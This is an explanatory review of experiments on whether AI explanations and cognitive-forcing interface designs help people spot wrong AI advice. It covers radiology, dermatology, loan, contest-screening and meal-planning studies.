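When the advice was wrong, participants with access to the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray 8.52 times per case, versus 6.04 for those without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer (5.12 seconds versus 4.26), though not for a larger share of their time. By contrast, the physicians in the simulated intensive-care unit, who were given explanations of the AI's reasoning, did not look back more at the chart or monitor when the advice was unsafe.

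Any effect on accuracy was much less clear. Participants correctly rejected 56.5% of the wrong advice with the card and 51.2% without it, or about one extra error caught for every three people. A gap this size could easily arise by chance, and Han and colleagues don't treat it as an improvement in diagnosis. They also caution that extra glances may reflect uncertainty as well as checking.

Checking an X-ray takes skill, so even a good pointer may not be enough. The groups also differed in experience, with students making up 15 of the 28 people with the card and 11 of the 28 without it.

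### Uses that don't require verification

Fok and Weld limit their argument to the accuracy and speed of individual decisions, and accept that explanations may be useful in other ways. Some of these could improve decisions indirectly. For example, a person who reads many explanations might learn the system's general weaknesses, and so know when to distrust its advice even if they can't verify it.

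*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites research in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail made people better at catching its errors in three domains. But those descriptions summarised the system's behaviour for people. Without them, people would have had to work out the pattern from individual explanations, which is difficult without feedback on which recommendations were wrong.

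People who want to contest a decision need different information than the person who makes it does. A refused loan applicant may only need to show that the lender had the wrong bank balance or used a factor that the law forbids, rather than prove that they will repay. A list of feature weights could reveal either problem. The loan officers in Chan's experiment likewise treated borrowers more equally after learning that race and gender had affected a risk score, although they couldn't tell from the explanation who would repay.

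Explanations may also teach people something new about the task. If a model does much better than doctors because it uses a sign they have overlooked, an explanation could point them to it, and they could look for it in later patients. But this requires people to study the explanation, and the participants in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* learned nothing about the task from recommendations with explanations.

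### Explanations that misreport the model

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Sun distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable the explanation seems to people, and utility, which is whether it helps them do what they want. A fluent explanation can be highly plausible and still be wrong about how the model reached its output.

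Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and construct an argument for it afterwards. The argument misdescribes how they found the answer, but if it is sound, it still shows that the answer is right. The two properties can occur in any combination:

| | Allows verification | Does not allow verification |
|---|---|---|
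| Faithful | The path that a maze-solving program found | The thousands of weights in a large linear model |
| Unfaithful | A valid proof written after a lucky guess | A paragraph that blames a low bank balance when the model relied on the applicant's postcode |

Faithfulness matters much more for the other uses. An applicant who reads the paragraph about the bank balance may spend a year saving, or challenge the wrong part of the decision, while the lender keeps using postcodes. An auditor who reads many such paragraphs will misjudge the system's weaknesses, and a doctor may learn to look for a sign that the model never used.

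Whether an explanation is faithful can also matter for a single decision when people can't verify the answer. An obviously bad reason, such as the mark outside the lung, may then be their best clue that the advice is unreliable. If the model relied on that mark but the explanation highlights lung tissue instead, the doctor misses the warning that a faithful explanation would have given.

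## Can a persuasive explanation make errors harder to catch?

An explanation can change how people use advice even when it gives them no way to check it. In conversation, good reasons suggest that a speaker knows the subject, because someone who is guessing usually struggles to explain the guess. People who judge a decision aid the same way may trust its advice more just because it comes with an explanation, or because the explanation is fluent and coherent.

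Bayes' rule shows when the habit is sound. If $E$ stands for seeing a fluent explanation, then

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid E)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{right})}{P(E \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Suppose a colleague is right 80% of the time, so the odds are 4 to 1. The colleague gives fluent reasons 90% of the time when right, but only 30% of the time when wrong. Hearing fluent reasons therefore triples the odds to 12 to 1, which justifies being about 92% sure. Now suppose a language model is also right 80% of the time but writes fluently whether it is right or wrong. Its fluency is no evidence that an answer is right, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. A reader used to colleagues will still feel 92% sure, and will have less reason to look for the one answer in five that is wrong.

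The figures are invented, but people do seem to make this kind of mistake. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites research by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) in which people who saw a language model's explanations tended to overestimate its accuracy.

### Explanations with nothing in them

Researchers can separate the presence of an explanation from its content by giving people an explanation with no content, which psychologists call a placebic explanation. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz introduced the idea in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978). An experimenter walked up to people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others were also told either that the experimenter was in a rush or that the experimenter needed to make copies, which is true of everyone using a photocopier.

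When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to the bare request, 93% agreed when they heard the empty reason and 94% when they heard the real one. With twenty pages, 24% agreed whether or not they heard the empty reason, and 42% agreed when they heard the real one. So people accepted an empty reason when the favour was small and seem to have listened more closely when it was large.

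Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tried the same thing with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They gave 30 people a prototype that recommended meals with either no explanation, a real one or a placebic one. People who saw the placebic explanation reported about as much trust as those who saw the real one. With so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. It also measured reported trust, not whether people accepted bad advice.

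*Quality Without Usefulness*, a preprint from May 2026, tested narrative explanations of a forecasting model. The explanations had scored well for quality in earlier research, but in four of five tasks they produced no significant gain in accuracy. In the task with a placebic control (text that looks like an explanation but carries no real information), confidence rose because there was text to read, whatever it contained. In the fifth task, accuracy fell from 30% to 15% when the explanation was present. The preprint interprets this as false reassurance, in which a coherent story hides the model's failure.

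However, the judges in all five tasks were language models, not people. The preprint suggests that people might do even worse, since fluent prose tends to sway them, but that is a guess. Its results are a reason to run the placebic comparison on human decisions made with advice that could be wrong, which neither of the two older experiments did.

### Does stronger wording persuade more?

If fluency is the problem, more persuasive explanations should do more damage. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* preregistered this hypothesis and tested it with 320 online participants. They judged either whether a person in census data earned more than a certain income or whether a secondary-school student passed a class. A quarter of the participants saw only GPT-4o's prediction. The others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, mildly persuasive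 or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word to discourage skipping, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

The hypothesis was mostly wrong. Accuracy was about the same in all four conditions. People followed the AI most often when the explanation was neutral, significantly more than when they saw only the AI's prediction ($p = 0.03$). The increase with the mildly persuasive style was close to significant, and reliance dropped back with the extreme style. The extreme explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have made people wary. People also took much longer to decide after reading them.

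So a neutral explanation is enough to make people follow advice more, whether it is right or wrong, and a persuasive style doesn't add to that effect. The persuasive styles may also have made people less likely to outperform the AI. Only 22.5% and 23.8% of the people who saw the two persuasive styles ended up more accurate than the AI, compared with 30.0% of those who saw the prediction alone and 31.2% of those who saw neutral explanations. With 80 people in each condition, differences of that size could be due to chance.

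In 2026, Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues publicly corrected a similar claim. They first called their paper "The Persuasion Paradox", according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). In one of their experiments, people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it explained itself in prose and 37.5% when it instead gave the probability that its answer was right. In August the researchers posted a revision with a new title and without the word "persuasion". The revision keeps both percentages but reports that the differences between the four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.055$). This is weak evidence for a real difference, and it doesn't show that there is none.

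### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

A field experiment at MIT Solve, a platform that runs yearly contests for social ventures, tested narrative explanations on real work. Evaluators had to decide which of 48 entries to a health equity contest met the minimum standard for the next round. They made each decision alone, with a pass or fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4 (the "black box" condition), or with a recommendation and a written rationale. Each evaluator worked under two of the three conditions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,002 decisions by 228 evaluators, about 13 each.

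The most informative result is in an earlier working paper, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *The Narrative AI Advantage*. Some of the contest's criteria were objective, meaning an evaluator could settle them from facts in the application, and others were subjective. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, including a rationale didn't change how often evaluators followed the recommendation. On subjective grounds, they followed it 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale.

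This is what we would expect if rationales persuade evaluators mainly when they can't check the claims. An evaluator can check whether an application includes a required detail, so the rationale adds little. But they can't determine from the application alone whether an idea is original enough, so a well-written rationale can sway them more.

Mouse records provide less clear evidence for the same conclusion. Evaluators who clicked more on recommendations to fail an entry on objective grounds overrode them more often, especially when there was a rationale. But they may have clicked more because they already doubted the recommendations.

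#### Did the explained advice beat no advice?

The versions of the research differ on this question. According to the 2025 abstract, evaluators in both AI conditions outperformed those who worked alone, and adding rationales to the recommendations did not further improve quality. A 2026 version, quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), states that black-box recommendations "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a software company's summary of the same research, makes the stronger claim that adding the explanation removed the improvement.

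The 2026 version used a panel of four human experts as its benchmark. The change between versions could come from different scoring of the decisions in 2025 or from a different statistical model. In both versions, recommendations alone helped, and adding rationales did not help any further. It is unclear whether people given rationales still did better than people working alone.

The 2026 version also gives a clearer picture of the errors. Okoone reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time in both AI conditions, compared with 54% when they worked without seeing its recommendations. The rationales therefore can't have raised overall agreement by much, but they did change which recommendations people followed. Evaluators became especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, so they accepted fewer entries that the panel would have rejected but also rejected more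 that it would have accepted. Lane and colleagues had already noted signs that the rationales led people to reject unconventional entries with high potential.

Wright quotes the researchers' explanation that narratives work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The evidence for harm is limited, however, because the study defines an error as a disagreement with four experts, and on subjective criteria other experts might have sided with the evaluators or with GPT-4. Nobody yet knows which rejected ventures would have succeeded.

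### Lay people and physicians look at skin

The evidence from medical diagnosis is firmer. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments using photographs of skin. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 under a different title. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 moles were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. An image-recognition model was right about 10 of the 12.

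Participants saw the model's prediction in one of four forms. The plainest gave the prediction and a confidence score. The others added a heat map, similar images with the same label, or a few lines of prose in which a version of GPT-4 that can read images justified the prediction. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with answers people gave without AI, in percentage points:

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
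|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prose from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays come in the same order in every column. Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. We would expect this if the displays differed in how strongly they influenced people rather than in how well they helped people judge. The overall differences between the displays were not significant, but the extra harm from prose when the AI was wrong was only just significant ($p = 0.035$).

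Two further results suggest that the content of the prose mattered less than its form. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and for how informative it was. When the AI was right, prose had its biggest advantage over the other displays among the explanations the dermatologists rated poorly, beating poor heat maps by about 12 points and poor sets of similar images by about 9. When the AI was wrong, people who saw prose became worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Zewe also reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article on the research, that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

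The bad explanations seldom invented anything. In one case the model labelled an odd-looking but harmless mole as melanoma, and its explanation was that one half did not match the other, a standard warning sign. The mole was a little uneven. A dermatologist knows how much unevenness is too much, but a lay reader may see the photograph differently after reading the explanation. Xu and colleagues concede that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone, so differently worded explanations might have been less misleading.

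#### How resilient were the physicians?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each, without a list to choose from. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. Without its help, the physicians put the correct condition first 11.5% of the time, and with it this rose by 21.5 percentage points.

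Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Prose gave them the smallest gain, 17.7 points compared with about 26 for the bare prediction, but that difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.268$). *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a firewall.

The figures don't quite justify that. Physicians were right only 11.5% of the time unaided, so even if all of them had copied every wrong diagnosis, their average accuracy could not have dropped by much more than 11 or 12 points, unless the cases the AI got wrong were ones they found unusually easy. Lay people started at about 70% and could have lost far more.

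The physicians' caution also made them less accurate. The AI was right in 79% of cases, so its advice should have raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis well above the 33% or so they reached. They included the correct diagnosis among their three in about 60% of cases, so they often seem to have listed the AI's answer second or third, or left it out. This is underreliance, at least by the usual definition, but it also protected them from wrong advice.

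Xu and colleagues also tested 320 medical students, to compare physicians with less experienced people on the same task. They called participants deferential if they were never right on a case that the AI got wrong, and the share of deferential participants was 6.7 points higher among students than among physicians. This supports the idea that experience protects people, but the measure also counts people who just find the task hard. If the AI gets two cases wrong, a lay person who ignores it completely and is right 70% of the time will still count as deferential about 9% of the time ($0.3^2$). A physician who ignores it and is right 11.5% of the time will count as deferential about 78% of the time ($0.885^2$).

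The same flaw affects the widely repeated finding that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. Deferential lay people were less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the rest), but some gap would appear even if nobody deferred.

Only prose made physicians' confidence track their accuracy better, though prose and heat maps both raised confidence slightly. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with prose and 0.08 without any AI. The benefit held when the AI was wrong, while the other displays made the match worse. The result is intriguing, but the reported $p$-value implies a group of fewer than 30 physicians.

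#### When the advice comes first

Part of the experiment varied when participants saw the AI's suggestion. Some answered before seeing it, while others saw it immediately and could reconsider after the researchers hid it. The order made no difference to final average accuracy among lay people or physicians.

Seeing the advice first raised the share of deferential participants. Among lay people the increase averaged 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians the increase was largest with prose explanations, at 19 points. The flaw in the measure matters less here, because the advice-first and answer-first groups faced equally hard cases and differed only in when they saw the advice. If the result holds up, having their own diagnosis to compare with the explanation helped protect physicians. This is one reason researchers recommend that people answer before they see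 advice.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The best evidence on the other side comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked alone. A second saw GPT-4's diagnosis in its standard form, with little or no explanation. A third saw a differential diagnosis of five candidates, each with a brief justification. The fourth saw a chain-of-thought explanation, in which GPT-4 went through the history and findings step by step before concluding.

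Radiologists given the step-by-step explanation were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, 9.7 points more often than those given the list of five, and 7.2 points more often than those given the standard output (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped physicians spot and correct the model's errors.

A breakdown by whether the diagnosis was right allows a test of that conclusion. Where the table gives a range, the figure depended on whether the explanation itself was correct:

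| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Right diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 75% | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Five candidates (first one counted) | 65% | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Radiologists accepted far fewer errors with the step-by-step explanation than with the list of five, but about as many as with the standard output. They followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with the full reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with almost none. The reasoning didn't help them catch mistakes, but unlike the lay people assessing moles, they were no worse at it after reading nearly 190 words of fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis.

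Much of the 7.2-point gain may have come from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, or one more correct diagnosis in every twenty cases. If radiologists follow a correct diagnosis about nine times in ten, the extra one could add as much as four or five points to their accuracy, depending on how many would have solved that case anyway.

The researchers accounted for this and for other differences between the groups in several ways, with mixed results. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists who saw the step-by-step format still did significantly better. When they used only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the radiologists scored 94.0% with the step-by-step format and 89.6% with the standard one, and the difference was no longer significant. Adjusting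 for the radiologists' backgrounds left the estimate at about 7 points but widened the interval to include zero (−0.9 to 14.9). Adjusting for reading time and text length reduced it to about 2.5 points, but that adjustment is probably too strict, since a long explanation is unlikely to help someone who doesn't spend time reading it.

GPT-4 alone still outperformed every group of radiologists, so they would have done better by copying it.

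### What protected the radiologists?

Expertise may explain the difference. In Zewe's article, Orson Xu, who led the dermatology research, suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and tests the explanation against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. The radiologists' results fit this account. The Chinese medical students described earlier gave up correct diagnoses more often when GPT-4o explained its wrong ones, which also fits if they did not yet know enough to challenge the explanations.

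At MIT Solve, expertise didn't seem to protect evaluators, since Lane and colleagues found the same effects in 72 experts as in 156 community screeners. But the study counted employees, sponsors and reviewers of MIT Solve as experts, and people in those roles may not be skilled at judging a health venture from a written application. An opinion about originality may also be impossible to refute, whatever the evaluator's skill. Expertise probably protects people only when it helps them check the particular claim in the explanation, as when a radiologist reading about a liver mass looks at the scan to see whether it is there.

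The task therefore matters as much as the reader. The radiologists could check each step against a history and a scan. The lay people also had the photograph, but a person needs to have seen many borders to judge whether one is "irregular". Xu and colleagues found that people did best relative to the AI on images with atypical symptoms or unexpected features. An AI's mistakes on such images may be easier to notice, even when its explanation is well written.

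The two medical experiments also produced their explanations in different ways. In the dermatology experiment, one model made the prediction and another then had to justify it, right or wrong, so the fluency of an explanation was no guide to whether its argument was sound. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before giving a diagnosis, which seems to have improved the diagnosis slightly. Its explanations still matched its diagnoses when those were wrong, and no incorrect diagnosis came with a correct step-by-step explanation.

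The list of five candidates helped radiologists catch errors least, even though it offered alternatives rather than arguing for one answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so physicians choose from it and stop considering anything else. It may also matter that GPT-4 was wrong in seven cases with this format, five with the standard output and four with the step-by-step version. These were not all the same cases, and the errors in some may have been harder to correct.

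Differences in error rates explain little of the contrast, because the rates were similar. The AI was wrong in 17% of the lay people's cases, about 21% of the primary care physicians' and 20% to 25% of the radiologists' in the two formats that matter most here. But the error rate does decide whether a persuasive explanation is worth having. For the lay people, prose added 4.8 points to the effect of a bare prediction when the AI was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong. If those amounts stayed the same for other models, prose would raise average accuracy whenever

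$$4.8\,p > 6.5\,(1-p)$$

which means whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The model in the experiment, at 83%, was well above that.

This calculation weights all errors equally, but some errors about melanoma are much worse than others. Most of the lay people's improvement came from recognising harmless moles, which spares them an unnecessary appointment, while a confident explanation that calls a melanoma harmless could lead to someone's death. If being misled counts three times as heavily as being helped, the AI has to be right about 80% of the time for the explanation to be worth adding.

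## Does making people think before they accept advice help?

Designers who suspect that people accept advice without thinking can change the interface rather than the explanation. They might make people answer before seeing the advice, or wait half a minute for it. Such steps, which researchers call cognitive forcing, are meant to interrupt quick, intuitive judgement at the moment of decision so that people reason about the advice before accepting it.

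### Origins in medical diagnosis

The idea comes from emergency medicine. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Pat Croskerry argued that thinking errors lie behind most wrong diagnoses in emergency departments, and that doctors can prevent many of them by learning to monitor how they think. One such error is to stop searching after finding an obvious diagnosis. For example, a doctor who spots a broken bone in the hand may miss a dislocated finger on the same X-ray. A forcing strategy against this error is to look for a second injury every time.

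Medical schools began teaching such strategies before anyone had tested them properly. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014), Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues compared 145 final-year medical students who took a 90-minute seminar on the strategies with 46 who had the time for private study. More than three weeks later, both groups diagnosed cases in a computer-based exam. When a case had two correct diagnoses, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for a second one. When a case had only one, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others reported a second diagnosis that did not exist. Some cases looked like a common condition but were a rarer one, and 45% of each group got those right. None of the differences was statistically significant.

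The researchers did not assign students at random, and the groups were too small to reveal a gap of much less than 20 percentage points. Sherbino and colleagues suggest that students may gain little from a technique against hasty intuition, because beginners already work through cases step by step. Experienced doctors might benefit more.

A seminar also relies on people remembering the technique weeks later. Buçinca and colleagues distinguish such training from forcing steps built into the decision itself, and cite medical studies in which the forcing steps worked better. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested one in a randomised trial. Doctors and medical students solved ten written cases online. After each case, half had to complete a checklist before they could go on. They had to consider whether they were sure, what was lacking,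 what would follow if the opposite were true, and what the worst case would be.

People with the checklist got 2.8 cases right on average, and people without it got 3.1. About three-quarters of the 300 volunteers dropped out or gave unusable answers, which left 76, fewer than half the number the researchers had planned for. People took only about 8% longer with the checklist, a difference that could be due to chance, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether some of them just clicked through it. In separate interviews, doctors and students liked the checklist, and it led some of them to safer treatment plans even when their diagnosis stayed wrong.

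Other medical trials have had better results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors diagnosed bipolar disorder in children more accurately from written cases. The medical evidence is therefore mixed, and it gave researchers studying AI advice a promising but unproven idea.

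### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing with AI advice on 199 online participants. For each meal photograph, participants chose which ingredient to remove and what to replace it with. The best replacement had far fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. Each choice had about ten options, so someone guessing would pick the right ingredient to remove about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

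The simulated AI was right for 75% of the meals. Each time it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, so it suggested replacing the next highest, which was low in carbohydrates. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so a participant could catch the mistake by noticing that, say, the rice on the plate was missing from the list.

The researchers tried three forcing designs:

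| Design | What participants saw | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|
| On demand | The advice and explanation appeared only if they clicked a button | People may resist unsolicited advice but attend to advice they have asked for |
| Answer first | They chose alone, then saw the advice and explanation and could change their answer | A disagreement may make people curious about the AI's reasons |
| Wait | A message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image | People may form their own answer meanwhile and test the explanation against it |

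For comparison, two simple designs, one of them with a confidence score, showed the advice and explanation immediately. A further condition had no AI. The researchers pooled the results of the three forcing designs and of the two simple ones:

| | No AI | Simple explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
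| Made both choices correctly when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Made both choices correctly, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient and cut the share who followed the AI's wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. But people without AI did much better than that, so forcing undid less than half of the damage from the wrong advice. On the full task, the share who copied the AI's wrong suggestion fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

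#### Why overall performance stayed the same

Forcing helped on wrong advice without raising overall performance, so it must have cost something on right advice. Buçinca and colleagues don't report that cost directly, but it follows from their averages. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the scored meals, so

$$\text{accuracy when the AI was right} = \frac{\text{overall accuracy} - 0.25 \times \text{accuracy when it was wrong}}{0.75}$$

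For finding the ingredient, this gives about 72% with simple explanations and 67% with forcing. For both choices together, it gives about 46% and 41%. Forcing therefore seems to have lowered both scores by about five points on three meals out of four. This roughly cancelled its gains on the fourth meal, which were 19 points for the ingredient and 6 points for both choices. These estimates are rough because the published averages are rounded and have margins of error of several points.

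If the gains and losses stayed the same with other AIs, forcing would help people find the ingredient whenever the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. It would help with the full task only if the AI was right less than about 56% of the time. The AI in the experiment was right 75% of the time, which is between the two thresholds.

People could have caught more errors by ignoring the AI more often, without judging its advice any better. The same averages allow a rough test. People found the ingredient 49% of the time on their own, so to raise accuracy on wrong advice from 8% to 27%, they would have had to ignore the AI on about 46% of meals. If they had ignored it equally often when it was right, their accuracy there would have fallen by about 15 points, but it fell by 5. So forcing seems to have made people somewhat more selective, unlike the explanations in most of the earlier experiments.

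The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so it is unclear which was responsible for the effect. It is also unclear how forcing worked. A 30-second wait may interrupt a habit of accepting advice, but it also removes the time saved by accepting it at once, which matters if people weigh effort against benefit. With every version, people did far worse than if they had always copied the AI's top suggestion, which would have made both choices correct on 75% of the meals.

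#### Did people dislike being forced to think?

According to the paper's abstract, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the ratings show a milder pattern. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.91 with simple explanations and 3.72 with forcing, and average willingness to use the system frequently was 3.78 and 3.62 respectively. Neither difference was significant. People found the task equally difficult either way, but they rated the system as significantly more complex with forcing (2.95 against 2.64).

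The stronger statement relies on correlations across participants. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted it less and liked it less did better. This could be because effective designs are unpleasant, or because people who notice an AI's mistakes come to trust it less.

#### Need for cognition

Some people enjoy effortful thinking and seek it out, while others avoid it. Psychologists measure this trait, called need for cognition, with a questionnaire. Buçinca and colleagues used a four-question version and split participants into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half:

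| When the AI was wrong | Need for cognition | Simple explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | High | 8% | 29% |
| | Low | 9% | 26% |
| Made both choices correctly | High | 2% | 11% |
| | Low | 3% | 6% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | High | 77% | 57% |
| | Low | 50% | 37% |

Both halves found the ingredient significantly more often with forcing, but only high scorers improved significantly on the full task. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think, and so might widen the gap between them and everyone else.

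The data only partly support this. The researchers tested each half separately, and a significant result in one half but not the other doesn't show that the halves differ. The gains in finding the ingredient were close, at 21 and 17 points. The gap on the full task may have more to do with skill. Across all meals, low scorers made both choices correctly less than 25% of the time, compared with more than 40% for high scorers, so some low scorers may have noticed the AI's mistake and then picked a poor replacement.

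High scorers gained at least as much as low scorers but liked forcing less. Their trust fell significantly, from 3.89 to 3.56, as did their willingness to use the system, from 3.75 to 3.44. Low scorers' ratings hardly changed.

### Later experiments

Researchers have since tried other ways of making people think, in other tasks. The results are less encouraging than the meal experiment.

#### Showing part of an explanation

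An interface can prompt people to think by showing only part of an explanation and leaving them to work out the rest. Sander de Jong and colleagues tested this in two studies, reported in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network in which every link had a length. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

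People who saw a partial explanation accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw none, but full explanations worked better still. This is probably because full explanations were easier to check, like the highlighted paths in the maze experiments. Someone who sees only half of a path has to work out the rest before they can add up its length. Partial explanations might work better where a full one persuades people without letting them check anything, but neither task tested that.

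People with a high need for cognition again benefited more, this time from explanations in general. The difficulty of the problem also mattered. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, De Jong (2026) reports that participants engaged with the forcing when they felt able to work out the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the suggestion. If this holds more widely, forcing will help least on hard problems, where people have the most trouble catching mistakes themselves.

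#### Meal planning for diabetes

In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) gave 108 people 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes. Participants answered each question alone, then with the AI's advice, and then with one of six additions to the advice. Some people saw a text explanation, a visual one, confidence levels for the AI and themselves, or a chart of how well they and the AI had done so far. Others had to state their own confidence or answer questions from the AI that prompted them to reflect on its suggestion.

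According to the abstract, accuracy improved with text explanations, confidence levels and the performance chart, while reflective questions and asking people for their own confidence may have lowered it. The evidence for this ranking is weak. Each addition had only 18 users, and the detailed results show no significant change for the two reflective designs ($p = 0.302$ and $0.674$) or the chart ($p = 0.092$). The detailed results are also inconsistent about which kind of explanation helped. The safest reading is that making people reflect produced no measurable gain.

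The experiment is more informative about answering first, because everyone did so. The AI was wrong in 486 of the 2,160 answers:

| | First answer right | Right after the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 71% | 80% |
| AI wrong | 42% | 26% |
| Overall | 65% | 68% |

When the AI was wrong, people gave up 94 of their 203 correct first answers, or 46%. Working out the answer first did not reliably protect them, just as it had not reliably protected the medical students who saw GPT-4o's diagnoses. Answering first may still be better than seeing the advice first, as the dermatology experiment with physicians suggests, but people who answer first still often rely too much on the AI.

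#### Questions about an AI's writing plan

Language models now often show a plan before they carry out a request, and approving a faulty plan will lead to a bad result. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing questions help people spot faults in such plans. In their online experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. The drafts followed the plans, including their errors.

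Participants first rated how ready the work was to use. One group then had to pick a step in the AI's plan and identify the assumptions behind it. Another had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted error.

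People who looked for assumptions overlooked the fewest errors, and people who answered the what-if question overlooked the most. Those two groups differed significantly ($p = 0.008$), but neither differed significantly from people who had no forcing question. The abstract's statement that the assumptions question reduced overreliance is too strong, because the experiment leaves open whether either question is better than none.

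A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, conflicts with that comparison and makes the assumptions group the least accurate. It also reverses the raw results for the tasks, so that people appear better at judging faulty plans than sound ones. The most likely explanation is that accuracy was entered backwards in that analysis.

People in the comparison group were also unusually attentive. They rated every draft twice and could earn a bonus for good feedback, so they had reasons to think without a forcing question. An ordinary user who can approve a plan with one click might gain more from such a question. In interviews with 12 other people, the researchers saw both kinds of question prompt participants to return to source documents they had overlooked, which suggests one way forcing could help.

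People's opinions were a poor guide to what worked. In the online experiment, people who had to answer both questions rated them as more helpful than the other groups rated a single question, but they did not overlook significantly fewer errors than anyone else. The doctors who praised the diagnostic checklist also benefited little from it.

#### Violence risk

*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested three forcing designs with 373 people who made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none reduced bias from AI recommendations. The designs did worst among people with a low need for cognition, a result that fits Buçinca and colleagues' conclusion better than the data from their own study do. Predictions of violence are also as hard to check in advance as predictions of loan default, whereas the missing ingredient in the meal task was visible in the photograph.

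### What forcing costs

Forcing people to think takes time, and how much that matters depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose the 30-second wait helps people find the right ingredient as much as the average forcing design did. Over 100 decisions, they would spend 50 minutes waiting. If the AI is wrong on 25 of those decisions, people would get about five more of the 25 right, which is roughly ten minutes of waiting for each error avoided. If the AI is wrong on only two, they would get 0.4 more right on average, which is over two hours of waiting for each error avoided.

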